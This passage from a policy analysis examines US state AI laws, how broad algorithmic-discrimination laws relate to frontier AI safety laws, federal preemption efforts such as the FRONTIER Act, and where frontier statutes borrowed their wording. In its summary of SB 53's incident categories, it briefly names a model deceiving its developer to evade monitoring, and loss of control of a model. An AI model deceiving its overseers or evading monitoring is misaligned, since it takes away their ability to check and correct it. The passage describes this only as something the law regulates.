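Texas narrowed its bill instead. HB 1709 combined duties like Colorado's with a list of banned uses that Ball says borrowed heavily from the EU. Its sponsor replaced it with HB 149, which became law in June 2025 and bans companies from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under HB 149, unequal results alone don't prove intent, so the law avoids the problem Polis raised in his signing letter.

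Connecticut's bill failed twice. In 2024 Lamont's veto threat stopped Maroney's first version, and in 2025 Maroney's second version, SB 2, passed the Senate but never got a vote in the House. In 2026 the legislature passed SB 5, the omnibus bill that covers chatbots and gives whistleblowers at frontier developers some protection.

Governors of both parties disliked broad duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination, so party control doesn't explain these failures. Youngkin was a Republican, but Lamont and Polis were Democrats whose party controlled their states' legislatures.

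### The case against these laws and the reply

Ball gave one of the fullest versions of the critics' case, beginning with cost. He had no figures for a law like Colorado's, so he used a think tank's estimate for the EU's AI Act, which has similar requirements. The think tank estimated that the Act would typically add 5–15% to a company's spending on AI, and at most 17%. Ball thought the real figure could be higher, because the think tank made its estimate before ChatGPT and assumed that most systems had a single purpose. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce raised a similar worry about small businesses, nearly a quarter of which it said already used AI.

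Critics also found the duties vague. Ball gave the example of an employer who uses ChatGPT to filter résumés before a person makes the final choice. The filter determines which résumés that person sees, but Ball couldn't tell whether this made it a "substantial factor". A narrow definition can also cause problems. New York City's 2021 law on hiring software applies only when the software makes the final decision, so employers can avoid it by adding a cursory human review.

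Jenifer Waller, a banking lobbyist, argued at the hearing on SB 318 that the bill's definitions would cover every card transaction a bank approved or denied, because banks use software to detect fraud. SB 189 deals with this by exempting fraud prevention.

Finally, discrimination is already illegal. Ball accepted that some algorithms discriminate, such as one that recommended less care for black patients because hospitals had spent less on them. But he thought civil rights and consumer protection law could deal with such cases after the fact. To show that the problem was small, he cited a Washington Post survey of police departments that found eight false arrests caused by facial recognition. The survey is weak evidence about hiring or lending, because a job applicant may never learn that software rejected them, whereas someone wrongly arrested is likely to find out why.

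Defenders of the laws rely on that difference. Kjersten Forseth, a lobbyist for the Colorado AFL-CIO, told the committee that workers and consumers "don't know when it's being used". People can't sue under civil rights law over a system they have never heard of. SB 189 addresses this problem by keeping the notices and explanations, but it doesn't address the argument for impact assessments, which could reveal bias in a system before it rejects anyone.

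Some defenders thought even the 2024 law was too weak. Consumer Reports welcomed the signing but asked legislators to strengthen the law before it took effect, and other consumer groups complained that companies could withhold information as trade secrets, according to MultiState.

SB 205 never took effect, so no one knows whether Ball's cost estimate was accurate or how much bias the assessments would have caught. The complaint about vagueness has the best support, because a task force that included both sides couldn't agree on the main terms after months of meetings.

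### Whether the backlash reached frontier bills

The backlash could have affected frontier bills by three routes:

- Legislators could become wary of any broad duty on AI companies.
- Drafters could turn to narrower designs that are easier to pass.
- Industry groups and governors could reuse their objections to discrimination laws against frontier bills.

Wariness and reused objections would support displacement, because a present-harm law would have used up goodwill. Narrower drafting would support facilitation.

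There is little sign that Colorado's experience put legislators off AI laws in general, since frontier bills passed while discrimination bills struggled. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, a month after Colorado's SB 318 failed. Newsom signed SB 53 a month after Polis signed the delay to Colorado's law, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 less than two months after Colorado replaced that law. Chatbot laws did well too, and Babwah Brennen counted 14 in 2026 as of July.

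Two of the three states with full frontier laws, California and Illinois, were also on Ball's list. Neither had first passed a general law like Colorado's. California's privacy regulator did issue rules on ADMT, so broad duties on automated decisions hadn't failed everywhere. The comparison also leaves out the states where wariness would matter most. Legislators in Virginia, for example, might have decided after the veto not to try a frontier bill, and that decision would leave no record.

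The laws affect different companies, which is probably why the opposition didn't spread further. SB 205 would have covered banks, landlords, employers and schools across Colorado, so all had a reason to lobby against it. SB 53 covers a few large AI developers, so a bank that fought SB 205 has little reason to fight it. One of those developers, Anthropic, supported SB 53.

The evidence that the backlash led to narrower frontier bills is mixed. SB 189 and SB 53 both rely mainly on disclosure, and neither imposes a general duty to prevent harm. But Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before Virginia's veto and before Colorado's first rewrite failed. He could learn more directly from Newsom's veto of his own SB 1047. And Illinois's frontier law added annual independent audits in the same year that Colorado dropped impact assessments.

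Connecticut fits this route better. Its legislature twice failed to pass a broad discrimination bill, then passed a set of narrower rules, including the one on frontier whistleblowers. But the narrow frontier provision could instead be a response to federal pressure or to Lamont's general caution about AI laws.

How easily opponents can reuse an objection depends on whether it fits a frontier law at all:

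| Objection to SB 205 | Does it fit frontier laws? |
|---|---|
| It is costly for small businesses | Hardly, because the laws cover only large developers |
| Civil rights law already covers the harm | No, because that law doesn't deal with weapons or cyberattacks |
| Its key terms are vague | Partly, because terms such as "foreseeable and material risk" also need interpretation |
| It compels speech | Possibly, because the laws make developers publish safety documents |
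| It adds to a patchwork of state laws | Yes, whatever the law requires |

The speech objection has done poorly so far. xAI also sued over a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data, and a federal district court refused to block that law while the case continued, according to Cooper and colleagues. xAI has appealed.

Clear examples of opponents citing Colorado's law against a particular frontier bill are hard to find. The closest evidence is a tendency to treat the two kinds of law as one. When SB 318 failed, The Colorado Sun listed bills in other states that it considered similar to Colorado's, including a California bill that Newsom had vetoed the previous autumn. The article doesn't name that bill, but the description fits SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risk, not discrimination. Readers could easily conclude from the list that governors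 kept rejecting the same idea.

Newsom's objection to SB 1047 was almost the reverse of the complaints about Colorado's SB 205. He faulted the bill for regulating models by their size and cost without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, the uses that SB 205 regulated. If Colorado's critics had persuaded him, he probably would not have made that argument.

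The patchwork objection extended to frontier laws through a proposal in Congress for a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation. Polis supported the moratorium, according to EPIC. It would have blocked frontier laws as well as Colorado's law. His office said that a strong national policy on AI consumer protection that supersedes state law "would be the best course of action", according to Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado’s restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium*. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had joined Polis in asking legislators to delay the state's law, but he was one of 40 attorneys general who opposed the moratorium.

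## Federal preemption as a response to the number of state bills

The patchwork objection can do more damage in Congress than in a state legislature, because Congress can override state law with federal law, which is called *preemption*. This creates another way for bills on present harms to displace frontier laws. State legislators introduce hundreds of bills on deepfakes, chatbots and hiring software, and companies and federal officials cite the number as proof that businesses face a patchwork of conflicting rules. If Congress then blocks state AI laws in general, the few frontier laws are blocked too, so a deepfake bill in one state could help to undo a frontier law in another.

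Present-harm laws could also protect frontier laws, as Leicht argued. People who want to keep state rules on fake nude images and children's chatbots have a reason to fight a general ban on state AI laws, and if they defeat it, state frontier laws survive too.

### How much the complaint depends on the number of bills

Supporters of preemption have used the number of state bills as an argument. MultiState, which tracked more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, wrote that December that others had presented the figure as a major reason for preemption. Sacks's "1,200" is one example. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports another from the trade group CCIA, whose chief economist, Trevor Wagener, counted 1,134 state bills in an analysis that put the federal savings from preemption at about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is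 extra tax revenue, which depends on his assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

Most of these bills never become law. Wagener found that states had enacted only 131 of them, and MultiState found that only a handful of the year's new laws put a broad mandate on companies that develop or use AI. Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) lists four states with laws that set rules for AI across the private sector: California, Colorado, Texas and Utah.

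Supporters of preemption often cite the number of states, so their argument doesn't require a count of bills. In March 2026 Sacks complained of "50 different state regulatory regimes", according to Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). The complaint is also older than most AI bills. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, traces it to the privacy law that Californians adopted by ballot initiative in 2020. Butler runs EPIC and opposes preemption, but the date suggests that companies would have asked for preemption even if states had introduced far fewer AI bills.

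A count of laws can also understate the burden on companies. One strict law in California can change a product nationwide, and companies pay lobbyists to fight bills that never pass. The complaint is stronger when it is about laws that conflict. At a conference in December 2026, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

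Frontier laws are a weaker example of a patchwork, because the three state laws are so similar apart from Illinois's audits.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into that year's budget bill. According to Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025), it covered state restrictions on AI's design, performance, civil liability and documentation. Its definition of AI included any computational process, even one based on ordinary statistics, that produces a score or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision. That would have included a landlord's software for scoring tenants.

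The House passed the budget bill with the moratorium in it. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas led the push for a version that, according to Butler, would have taken funding away from states that enforced AI rules. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate voted 99–1 for the amendment on July 1, 2025.

No state had a frontier law yet, so nearly all the laws that states stood to lose that summer addressed present harms. The vote also left states free to pass frontier laws, and Newsom signed the first one three months later.

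Senators were probably less opposed to preemption than the vote margin suggests. Once the moratorium was clearly going to lose, its supporters had little reason to vote for it. Cruz said in September that the idea was "not at all dead", and supporters tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defense bill later that year.

### Executive Order 14365

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It could not override any state law by itself, because preemption generally needs an act of Congress or a federal rule that Congress has authorised. Instead, it told federal agencies to put pressure on the states. Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* sets out the main steps:

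- The Justice Department had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. States with such laws would lose access to what remained of a federal broadband program, known as BEAD, and other agencies would consider similar conditions on their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national standard for AI reporting and disclosure that overrides conflicting state rules.
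- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make companies alter a model's outputs.
- White House advisers would draft a federal law to preempt conflicting state laws, leaving states in charge of child safety, AI infrastructure and their own purchases of AI.

Frontier laws rely heavily on reporting and disclosure, so the reporting standard was the agency step most likely to affect them. None of the exemptions covered these laws.

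The order named only one state law, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The administration's main example was therefore a present-harm law, which supports the displacement argument. But according to MultiState, a draft that leaked in November also criticized SB 53, a frontier law, as "premised on the purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risk. That objection was to the law's content, so it would have applied even if there had been fewer deepfake bills.

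The agencies moved slowly. The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026 and joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law in April, but National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* found in May that the other agencies' steps had stalled. A June report by the Associated Press, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026), found no sign that the White House had withheld money over a state AI law or gone to court against one, though the finding about court action overlooks the Colorado case.

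A four-page framework released on March 20, 2026, proposed that Congress preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" but spare general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. Under the framework, states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" or to penalise developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully. Frontier laws would probably be preempted because they regulate how companies develop and test models, while many child-safety laws would remain in force.

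The administration accepts some federal oversight of frontier models. In June 2026 Trump signed an order establishing voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Part of the administration's objection to AI regulation is that states are doing it.

### The FTC's proposed statement

On July 1, 2026, nearly four months after the order's deadline, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the statement relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC reasons that users expect an AI system to pursue the goals they give it, so a company that secretly steers the system's answers toward an ideological goal may be deceiving them.

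Under this argument, a state law that pushes companies to do this conflicts with federal law. The FTC's announcement (2026) describes such a law as "impliedly preempted", meaning that federal law overrides it because of the conflict, even though Congress never expressly said so. Its example is Colorado's 2024 law, which Colorado had replaced in May.

EPIC (2026) replied that companies don't deceive anyone by obeying consumer protection laws, and that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The digital rights group EFF (2026) and its allies also said the FTC lacks this authority, and argued that the statement violates the First Amendment because it would let the FTC decide which AI outputs are accurate enough.

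Even if courts accepted the theory, it would hardly apply to frontier AI laws, because a company can publish a safety plan or report an incident without changing its model's answers.

### Whether federal pressure slowed the states

By July 1, 2026, 29 states had enacted AI laws that year, down from 39 by the same date in 2025, according to Babwah Brennen. The number of laws fell much less, from 121 to 109, because the states that passed AI laws averaged 3.8 each, up from 3.1.

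Ten of the 21 states without a new AI law were still in session. If all ten passed one, the total would reach 39, short of the 46 states that did so in 2025. Four states hold no regular session in even-numbered years, which may explain part of the drop.

Babwah Brennen, who suspects that federal pressure played a part, is careful about the cause. If the pressure worked, one would expect Republican states and states with a lot of broadband money at stake to hold back most. The evidence for this is weak:

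- 61% of the states where Republicans control the governorship and both chambers had passed an AI law, compared with 69% of those that Democrats control.
- States that had passed one had an average of $742 million in BEAD funding, and the others had $921 million. Moving California into the first group reverses the pattern, to $874 million and $780 million. California has since enacted AI laws.

The subjects of the laws changed more clearly, with states shifting toward child safety, data centers and consumer protection. The first two overlap with the order's exemptions. Babwah Brennen expects both would have drawn attention anyway, but suggests the exemptions may have weakened the order's chilling effect. Eight Republican-controlled states and six Democratic-controlled ones passed laws on companion chatbots or something similar.

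The exemptions could therefore displace frontier bills even if committees have time for them, because a legislator who wants to act on AI without provoking the White House has a reason to choose a chatbot bill instead. How many legislators made that choice is unknown, and frontier bills were already rare before the order.

### The FRONTIER Act

The Great American AI Act, the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people use AI. According to Roll Call, Trahan's office said the draft would preempt a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks, and would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call notes that the draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law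 and preempting it.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, followed on July 23. It covers *frontier models*, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). An operation is one calculation, such as multiplying two numbers, so the threshold measures total computation, not speed. The total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training. A hypothetical data center performing 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second would reach the threshold in 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about 12 days.

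The bill's duties increase with a developer's size:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks, and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
- Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year. These are companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.
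- Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, must also hire a licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

In return, Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" covering catastrophic risk disclosures, third-party audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the section's targets. The June draft's three-year limit is gone, so the preemption would last until Congress changed it.

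The bill's *savings clauses*, which list what states may still do, protect most present-harm laws. On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a summary of a new version that replaces Section 9(b) with *floor preemption*, which overrides weaker state laws and leaves stricter ones in force. She hadn't released the full text by the end of November. The table assumes that the new version keeps the savings clauses.

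| State law | Under the July text | Under floor preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier law weaker than the bill | Overridden | Overridden |
| Frontier law stricter than the bill | Overridden | Stands |
| Law protecting minors from AI harms | Stands | Stands |
| Rules for employers or landlords that use AI | Stands | Stands |
| General civil rights or fraud law | Stands | Stands |
| Rules for the state's own use of AI | Stands | Stands |

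Under the July text, therefore, frontier laws would be almost the only AI laws preempted. The usual fear is that preemption would eliminate them along with deepfake and chatbot laws.

The boundary is less clear for incident reporting. That part of Section 9 has "frontier AI" in its heading, but it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including the failure of a safeguard. If a state required chatbot developers to report cases in which their safeguards failed a suicidal adult, the clause on minors wouldn't protect that law. The clause on companies that use AI might not either, because the duty would fall on developers. A court would have to decide whether Section 9 preempts the law.

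Floor preemption requires someone to decide which law is stricter, which can be difficult. For example, a state might require two audits a year where the federal law requires one, but set much lower fines. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide. A floor would also give industry less of the uniformity it wants, since companies would still have to follow every stricter state law.

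### Who defended state laws, and what they were defending

Some opponents of preemption defended states' power to legislate. According to Brookings, NCSL, which represents state legislatures, argued that the moratorium would stifle state authority and innovation. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who had proposed his own package of AI rules, responded to Trump's order by saying it "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action".

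In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act. They warned that the tech industry would use it in court "to strike down state measures", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One signer was Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had sponsored a frontier AI bill in Utah.

Others defended state protections for families, children and consumers. Brad Carson, who leads the AI safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that state lawmakers had spent two decades "fighting for families and communities" while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but opposed preemption. He argued that states had already done far more than the draft on "child safety and consumer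 protections".

Steinhauser's argument is a clear example of present-harm laws helping frontier laws. His group exists to address the dangers of advanced AI, but he used present-harm laws to oppose a bill that would override frontier laws. He could make that argument only because states had passed present-harm laws.

A broad coalition opposed preemption. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* credits the moratorium's defeat to state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, lists the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge among the critics of the June draft's preemption, along with the AFL-CIO, whose Colorado branch had defended that state's discrimination law. The draft's supporters included the trade associations Business Software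 Alliance and Information Technology Industry Council.

In March 2026, after the moratorium's defeat, Blackburn proposed a bill that combined preemption with protections for "children, creators, conservatives, and communities". *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes this as an attempt to overcome earlier resistance in Congress, including from Republicans. Sponsors have little reason to make concessions to groups that can't block a bill, so supporters of preemption probably thought that child-safety groups and artists had helped to defeat the moratorium.

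It's harder to say whether the moratorium would have passed if there had been no present-harm laws to defend. Many Republicans dislike federal control of the states on any subject. Representative Chip Roy of Texas, a staunch conservative, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Voters also wanted more AI regulation in general. In an Annenberg survey that Hendrix cites, 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The vote against the moratorium was 99–1, so it might well have failed even if some of these groups had not opposed it.

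### A bargain that gives up frontier laws

The coalition protects frontier laws only while preemption also threatens laws its other members care about. If Congress promises to exempt child-safety laws, parents' groups may stop fighting preemption, which would leave frontier advocates with fewer allies in defending their laws.

Blackburn's bill is the best evidence that this could happen. Her amendment removed the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but less than nine months later she proposed to preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, as National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026) reports. She was willing to give up those laws in a package that protected children and artists.

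The White House framework offered similar terms two days later. Neil Chilson, a former FTC official who now works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told the Associated Press that it read as "an attempt to build a larger tent". Democratic representative Josh Gottheimer complained that it failed to hold AI companies accountable "under the guise of protecting children, communities, and creators".

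Some supporters of frontier regulation accept part of this bargain. At the December conference, Fiefia said states should keep control of children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He still plans to reintroduce his frontier bill in Utah, so he evidently doesn't think states should wait for Congress to act.

A bargain would set back frontier regulation only if the federal replacement were weaker than the state laws. The framework recommended against creating a new federal body to regulate AI, and proposed relying on existing agencies and industry-led standards instead. If Congress preempted state frontier laws on those terms, developers could end up with fewer binding duties than they have now. The FRONTIER Act's July text would be a better bargain, because it requires independent audits nationwide and lets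 the government suspend a dangerous model. Its main drawback is that states couldn't add stricter disclosure, audit or reporting rules if the federal ones proved too weak.

So far no such bargain has become law. Sponsors keep offering one, which suggests they see child safety as the more popular cause and frontier laws as easier to give up.

### The position in December 2026

On November 22 the National Governors Association (NGA) proposed its own division of responsibilities. Washington would oversee national and international risks, and states would keep their authority to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. The NGA's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) names two Democrats, Wes Moore of Maryland and Josh Stein of North Carolina, and two Republicans, Mike Braun of Indiana and Spencer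 Cox of Utah, as leaders of the council that wrote it.

The governors' proposal resembles the bargain that spares child-safety law and gives up frontier law, since catastrophic risk is clearly a national risk. But federal oversight doesn't have to exclude the states, so the proposal could be compatible with floor preemption, which gives the federal government the lead but lets states go further. The governors also warned against federal overreach and would judge any preemption proposal against their association's existing principles on federalism, according to Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026).

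The November elections made broad preemption less likely. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They also took full control of six more state governments, which matters because all three states with full frontier laws so far were under Democratic control.

Trahan might now advance the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to her changes. Lau and colleagues report that, besides floor preemption, the new version would require disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models. But 56 senators are four short of the 60 that most bills need, and Trump could veto a bill that leaves stricter state laws in place.

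Obernolte still hoped in late November that Congress would pass a bipartisan AI bill before the end of the year. At the December conference, Fiefia wasn't confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive law within 12 months, and Butler didn't expect a president to sign one in that time. Schruers expected some federal action but questioned how comprehensive it would be. Until Congress acts, the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois remain on the books.

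## Legal text and machinery that frontier laws take from earlier AI laws

Adapting an existing law is much easier than writing a new one. If frontier bills take their definitions, reporting duties and enforcement clauses from laws on deepfakes, chatbots and automated decisions, those earlier laws make the frontier bills easier to write. Anyone can check for this borrowing because statutes are public.

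Frontier AI laws borrow less from earlier AI laws than the facilitation argument would predict. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois copy mostly from each other. Other parts seem to come from developers' own safety policies and from older laws on employment, privacy and cybersecurity. The clearest borrowing from a present-harm law is the definition of artificial intelligence in Illinois's frontier law, which hardly affects whom that law covers.

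### What the three frontier laws require

California's SB 53 came first. It applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold as in the FRONTIER Act, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). To count as a *large frontier developer*, a developer must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

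Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- harm that results from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) that causes death or injury
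- a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics, from how they measure dangerous capabilities to how they protect unreleased models from theft. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

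New York and Illinois adopted nearly all of this. The main differences are in the amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) and SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
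| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Statement of who owns the developer | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

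The RAISE Act originally covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The amended version uses California's revenue threshold instead.

New York also copied the reasons California gave for its law. SB 53 opens with praise for the state's "remarkable public and private universities" and lists wildfire forecasting among the benefits of AI. The amended RAISE Act contains both, although wildfires are a much smaller problem in New York than in California.

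Illinois's SB 315 then combined the California and New York laws. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes the bill as modeled on both. Its whistleblower rules closely follow California's, while its 72-hour deadline, higher penalty for repeat violations and ownership statement match New York's. Only the annual audit was new, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes.

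Newsom encouraged this kind of copying in his signing statement, where he called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Legislators writing a frontier bill can now use that law as a model, so they have little need to borrow from a chatbot law. Present-harm laws could have helped most with the first frontier law, when there was no earlier one to copy.

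### Where each part comes from

Two laws can both require incident reports without either having copied the other. Identical wording is better evidence of a common source, though it doesn't show which law came first. The table separates shared requirements from identical wording.

| Part of the frontier laws | Likely source | Link to present-harm AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | An international definition by the OECD | Identical wording in Illinois, which points to its law on digital replicas |
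| Definition of a foundation model | The European Parliament's 2023 draft of the EU AI Act | Nearly identical wording, in a bill that began with present harms |
| Duties on developers | SB 1047 | Likeness: Colorado's SB 205 also put duties on developers |
| Published safety framework | Developers' own safety policies | Likeness: Colorado required risk programs, and California requires chatbot protocols |
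| Incident reports | Cybersecurity law | Likeness: SB 205 required reports of discrimination |
| Civil penalties and enforcement by the attorney general | Privacy and consumer protection law | Likeness: SB 205 and many chatbot laws rely on the attorney general |
| Independent audits | The audit clause that California dropped from SB 53 | Likeness: New York City requires bias audits of hiring software |
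| Whistleblower protection | State employment law | None |
| Ownership statement and fees | Supervision of financial companies | None |
| Revenue threshold | California's consumer privacy law | None |
| Compute threshold | President Biden's 2023 executive order | None |
| Definition of catastrophic risk | SB 1047's definition of "critical harm" | None |

Only the first two of the 12 rows involve matching text. Five more show similarities, but in each case another source seems at least as likely.

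California's SB 53 in effect made an existing industry practice compulsory when it required safety frameworks, and it does not appear to have taken that requirement from an earlier AI law. A drafter could have started from Colorado's SB 205, which would have made companies run a risk management program. But according to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already adopted frontier frameworks voluntarily, and the law was necessary because not all of them reported enough.

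Concern about present harms may have influenced that practice. SB 53 lets developers put the required information in a "model card", a document that describes what a model is for and how well it works. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and other researchers proposed model cards in 2018, partly so that developers would report whether a model worked worse for some groups of people than for others. Frontier developers later used the same format to report dangerous capabilities. SB 53 therefore draws on work on bias, but researchers and companies did that work, so it isn't evidence that present-harm *bills* helped.

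The incident-reporting rules in frontier laws seem to draw more on cybersecurity rules than on earlier AI laws. New York and Illinois set a 72-hour deadline, as do New York's cybersecurity rules for financial companies, whereas SB 205 gave companies 90 days to report discrimination to the attorney general. A breach and a dangerous model both call for a quick warning, but a company may need months of data to detect discrimination.

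The whistleblower provisions mostly extend laws that predate AI. SB 53 lets employees use a hotline that California already ran under its labor code. SB 315 lets employees use the Illinois attorney general's existing Workplace Rights Hotline and amends the state's general Whistleblower Act, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Illinois keeps incident reports confidential by adding them to the exemptions from its public records law, a long list that already includes library users' borrowing records.

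SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold also uses the same phrase as an older law outside AI. California's privacy law covers businesses that "had annual gross revenues in excess of" a set amount, originally $25 million, in the preceding calendar year.

The compute threshold repeats the wording of Biden's executive order almost exactly. The states kept the threshold after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

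The origin of the enforcement provisions is harder to trace. All three frontier laws leave the penalties to the attorney general, and New York and Illinois expressly rule out a *private right of action*, which would let individuals sue under the statute. Colorado's SB 205 made the same choice, but so did most state privacy laws before it. Legislators could have learned from the fight over SB 205, or equally from a decade of privacy bills, that businesses would accept a law more readily if only the attorney general could enforce it.

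### One definition, from the OECD to Illinois

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023. It now defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can affect physical or virtual environments. The OECD adds that AI systems vary in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after release.

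In August 2024 Illinois put the first sentence of the OECD's definition of AI into a law for performers, the Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act (Illinois General Assembly, *Public Act 103-0830*). The law leaves out the OECD's second sentence and adds that AI includes generative AI. It covers contracts that let a company create a *digital replica*, a realistic imitation of someone's voice or appearance, to do work the person would otherwise have done. A studio can't enforce such a clause if the clause doesn't describe how the studio will use the replica and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union agreement that covers replicas. Illinois used the same definition of AI that year in *Public Act 103-0836*, which updated people's rights over commercial use of their identity.

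SB 315 defines artificial intelligence by reference to the performers' law, so a frontier law depends directly on a law about digital replicas.

To see how much this matters, suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. SB 315 applies several tests:

1. The model has to be AI. It meets the borrowed definition, but so does an ordinary spam filter.
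2. It has to be a foundation model, which means that the developer trained it on broad data, designed it for general use and made it adaptable to many tasks. The spam filter fails here.
3. It has to exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This model does, by a factor of two.
4. For the heavier duties, the developer's revenue has to exceed $500 million. This company's revenue is four times that.

The definition of AI has almost no effect on what SB 315 covers, because anything that meets the later tests would also meet the definition. An earlier frontier bill in the Illinois General Assembly defined an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", the phrase that SB 53 uses. Without the performers' law, SB 315 could have used that phrase and covered the same companies.

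The cross-reference also means that legislators could change the frontier law by accident if they later narrow the definition to solve a problem with digital replicas.

California's SB 53 moves the point about autonomy into the main sentence of its definition and leaves out the OECD's examples. The words "engineered or machine-based" also appear in a 2023 AI risk guide from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2024 California added this definition to several existing laws through AB 2885, but SB 1047, a frontier bill, also used it that year. The two kinds of bill shared a definition, but it isn't clear that either took it from the other.

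### How Connecticut put frontier text into an omnibus bill

An omnibus bill can carry frontier provisions even if they share no wording with the rest of it, and Connecticut's SB 5 is the best US example so far. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) lists 39 sections, on subjects including chatbots, hiring software, social media, layoffs and computer science lessons. The frontier provisions fill one section, which is about five of the law's 74 pages.

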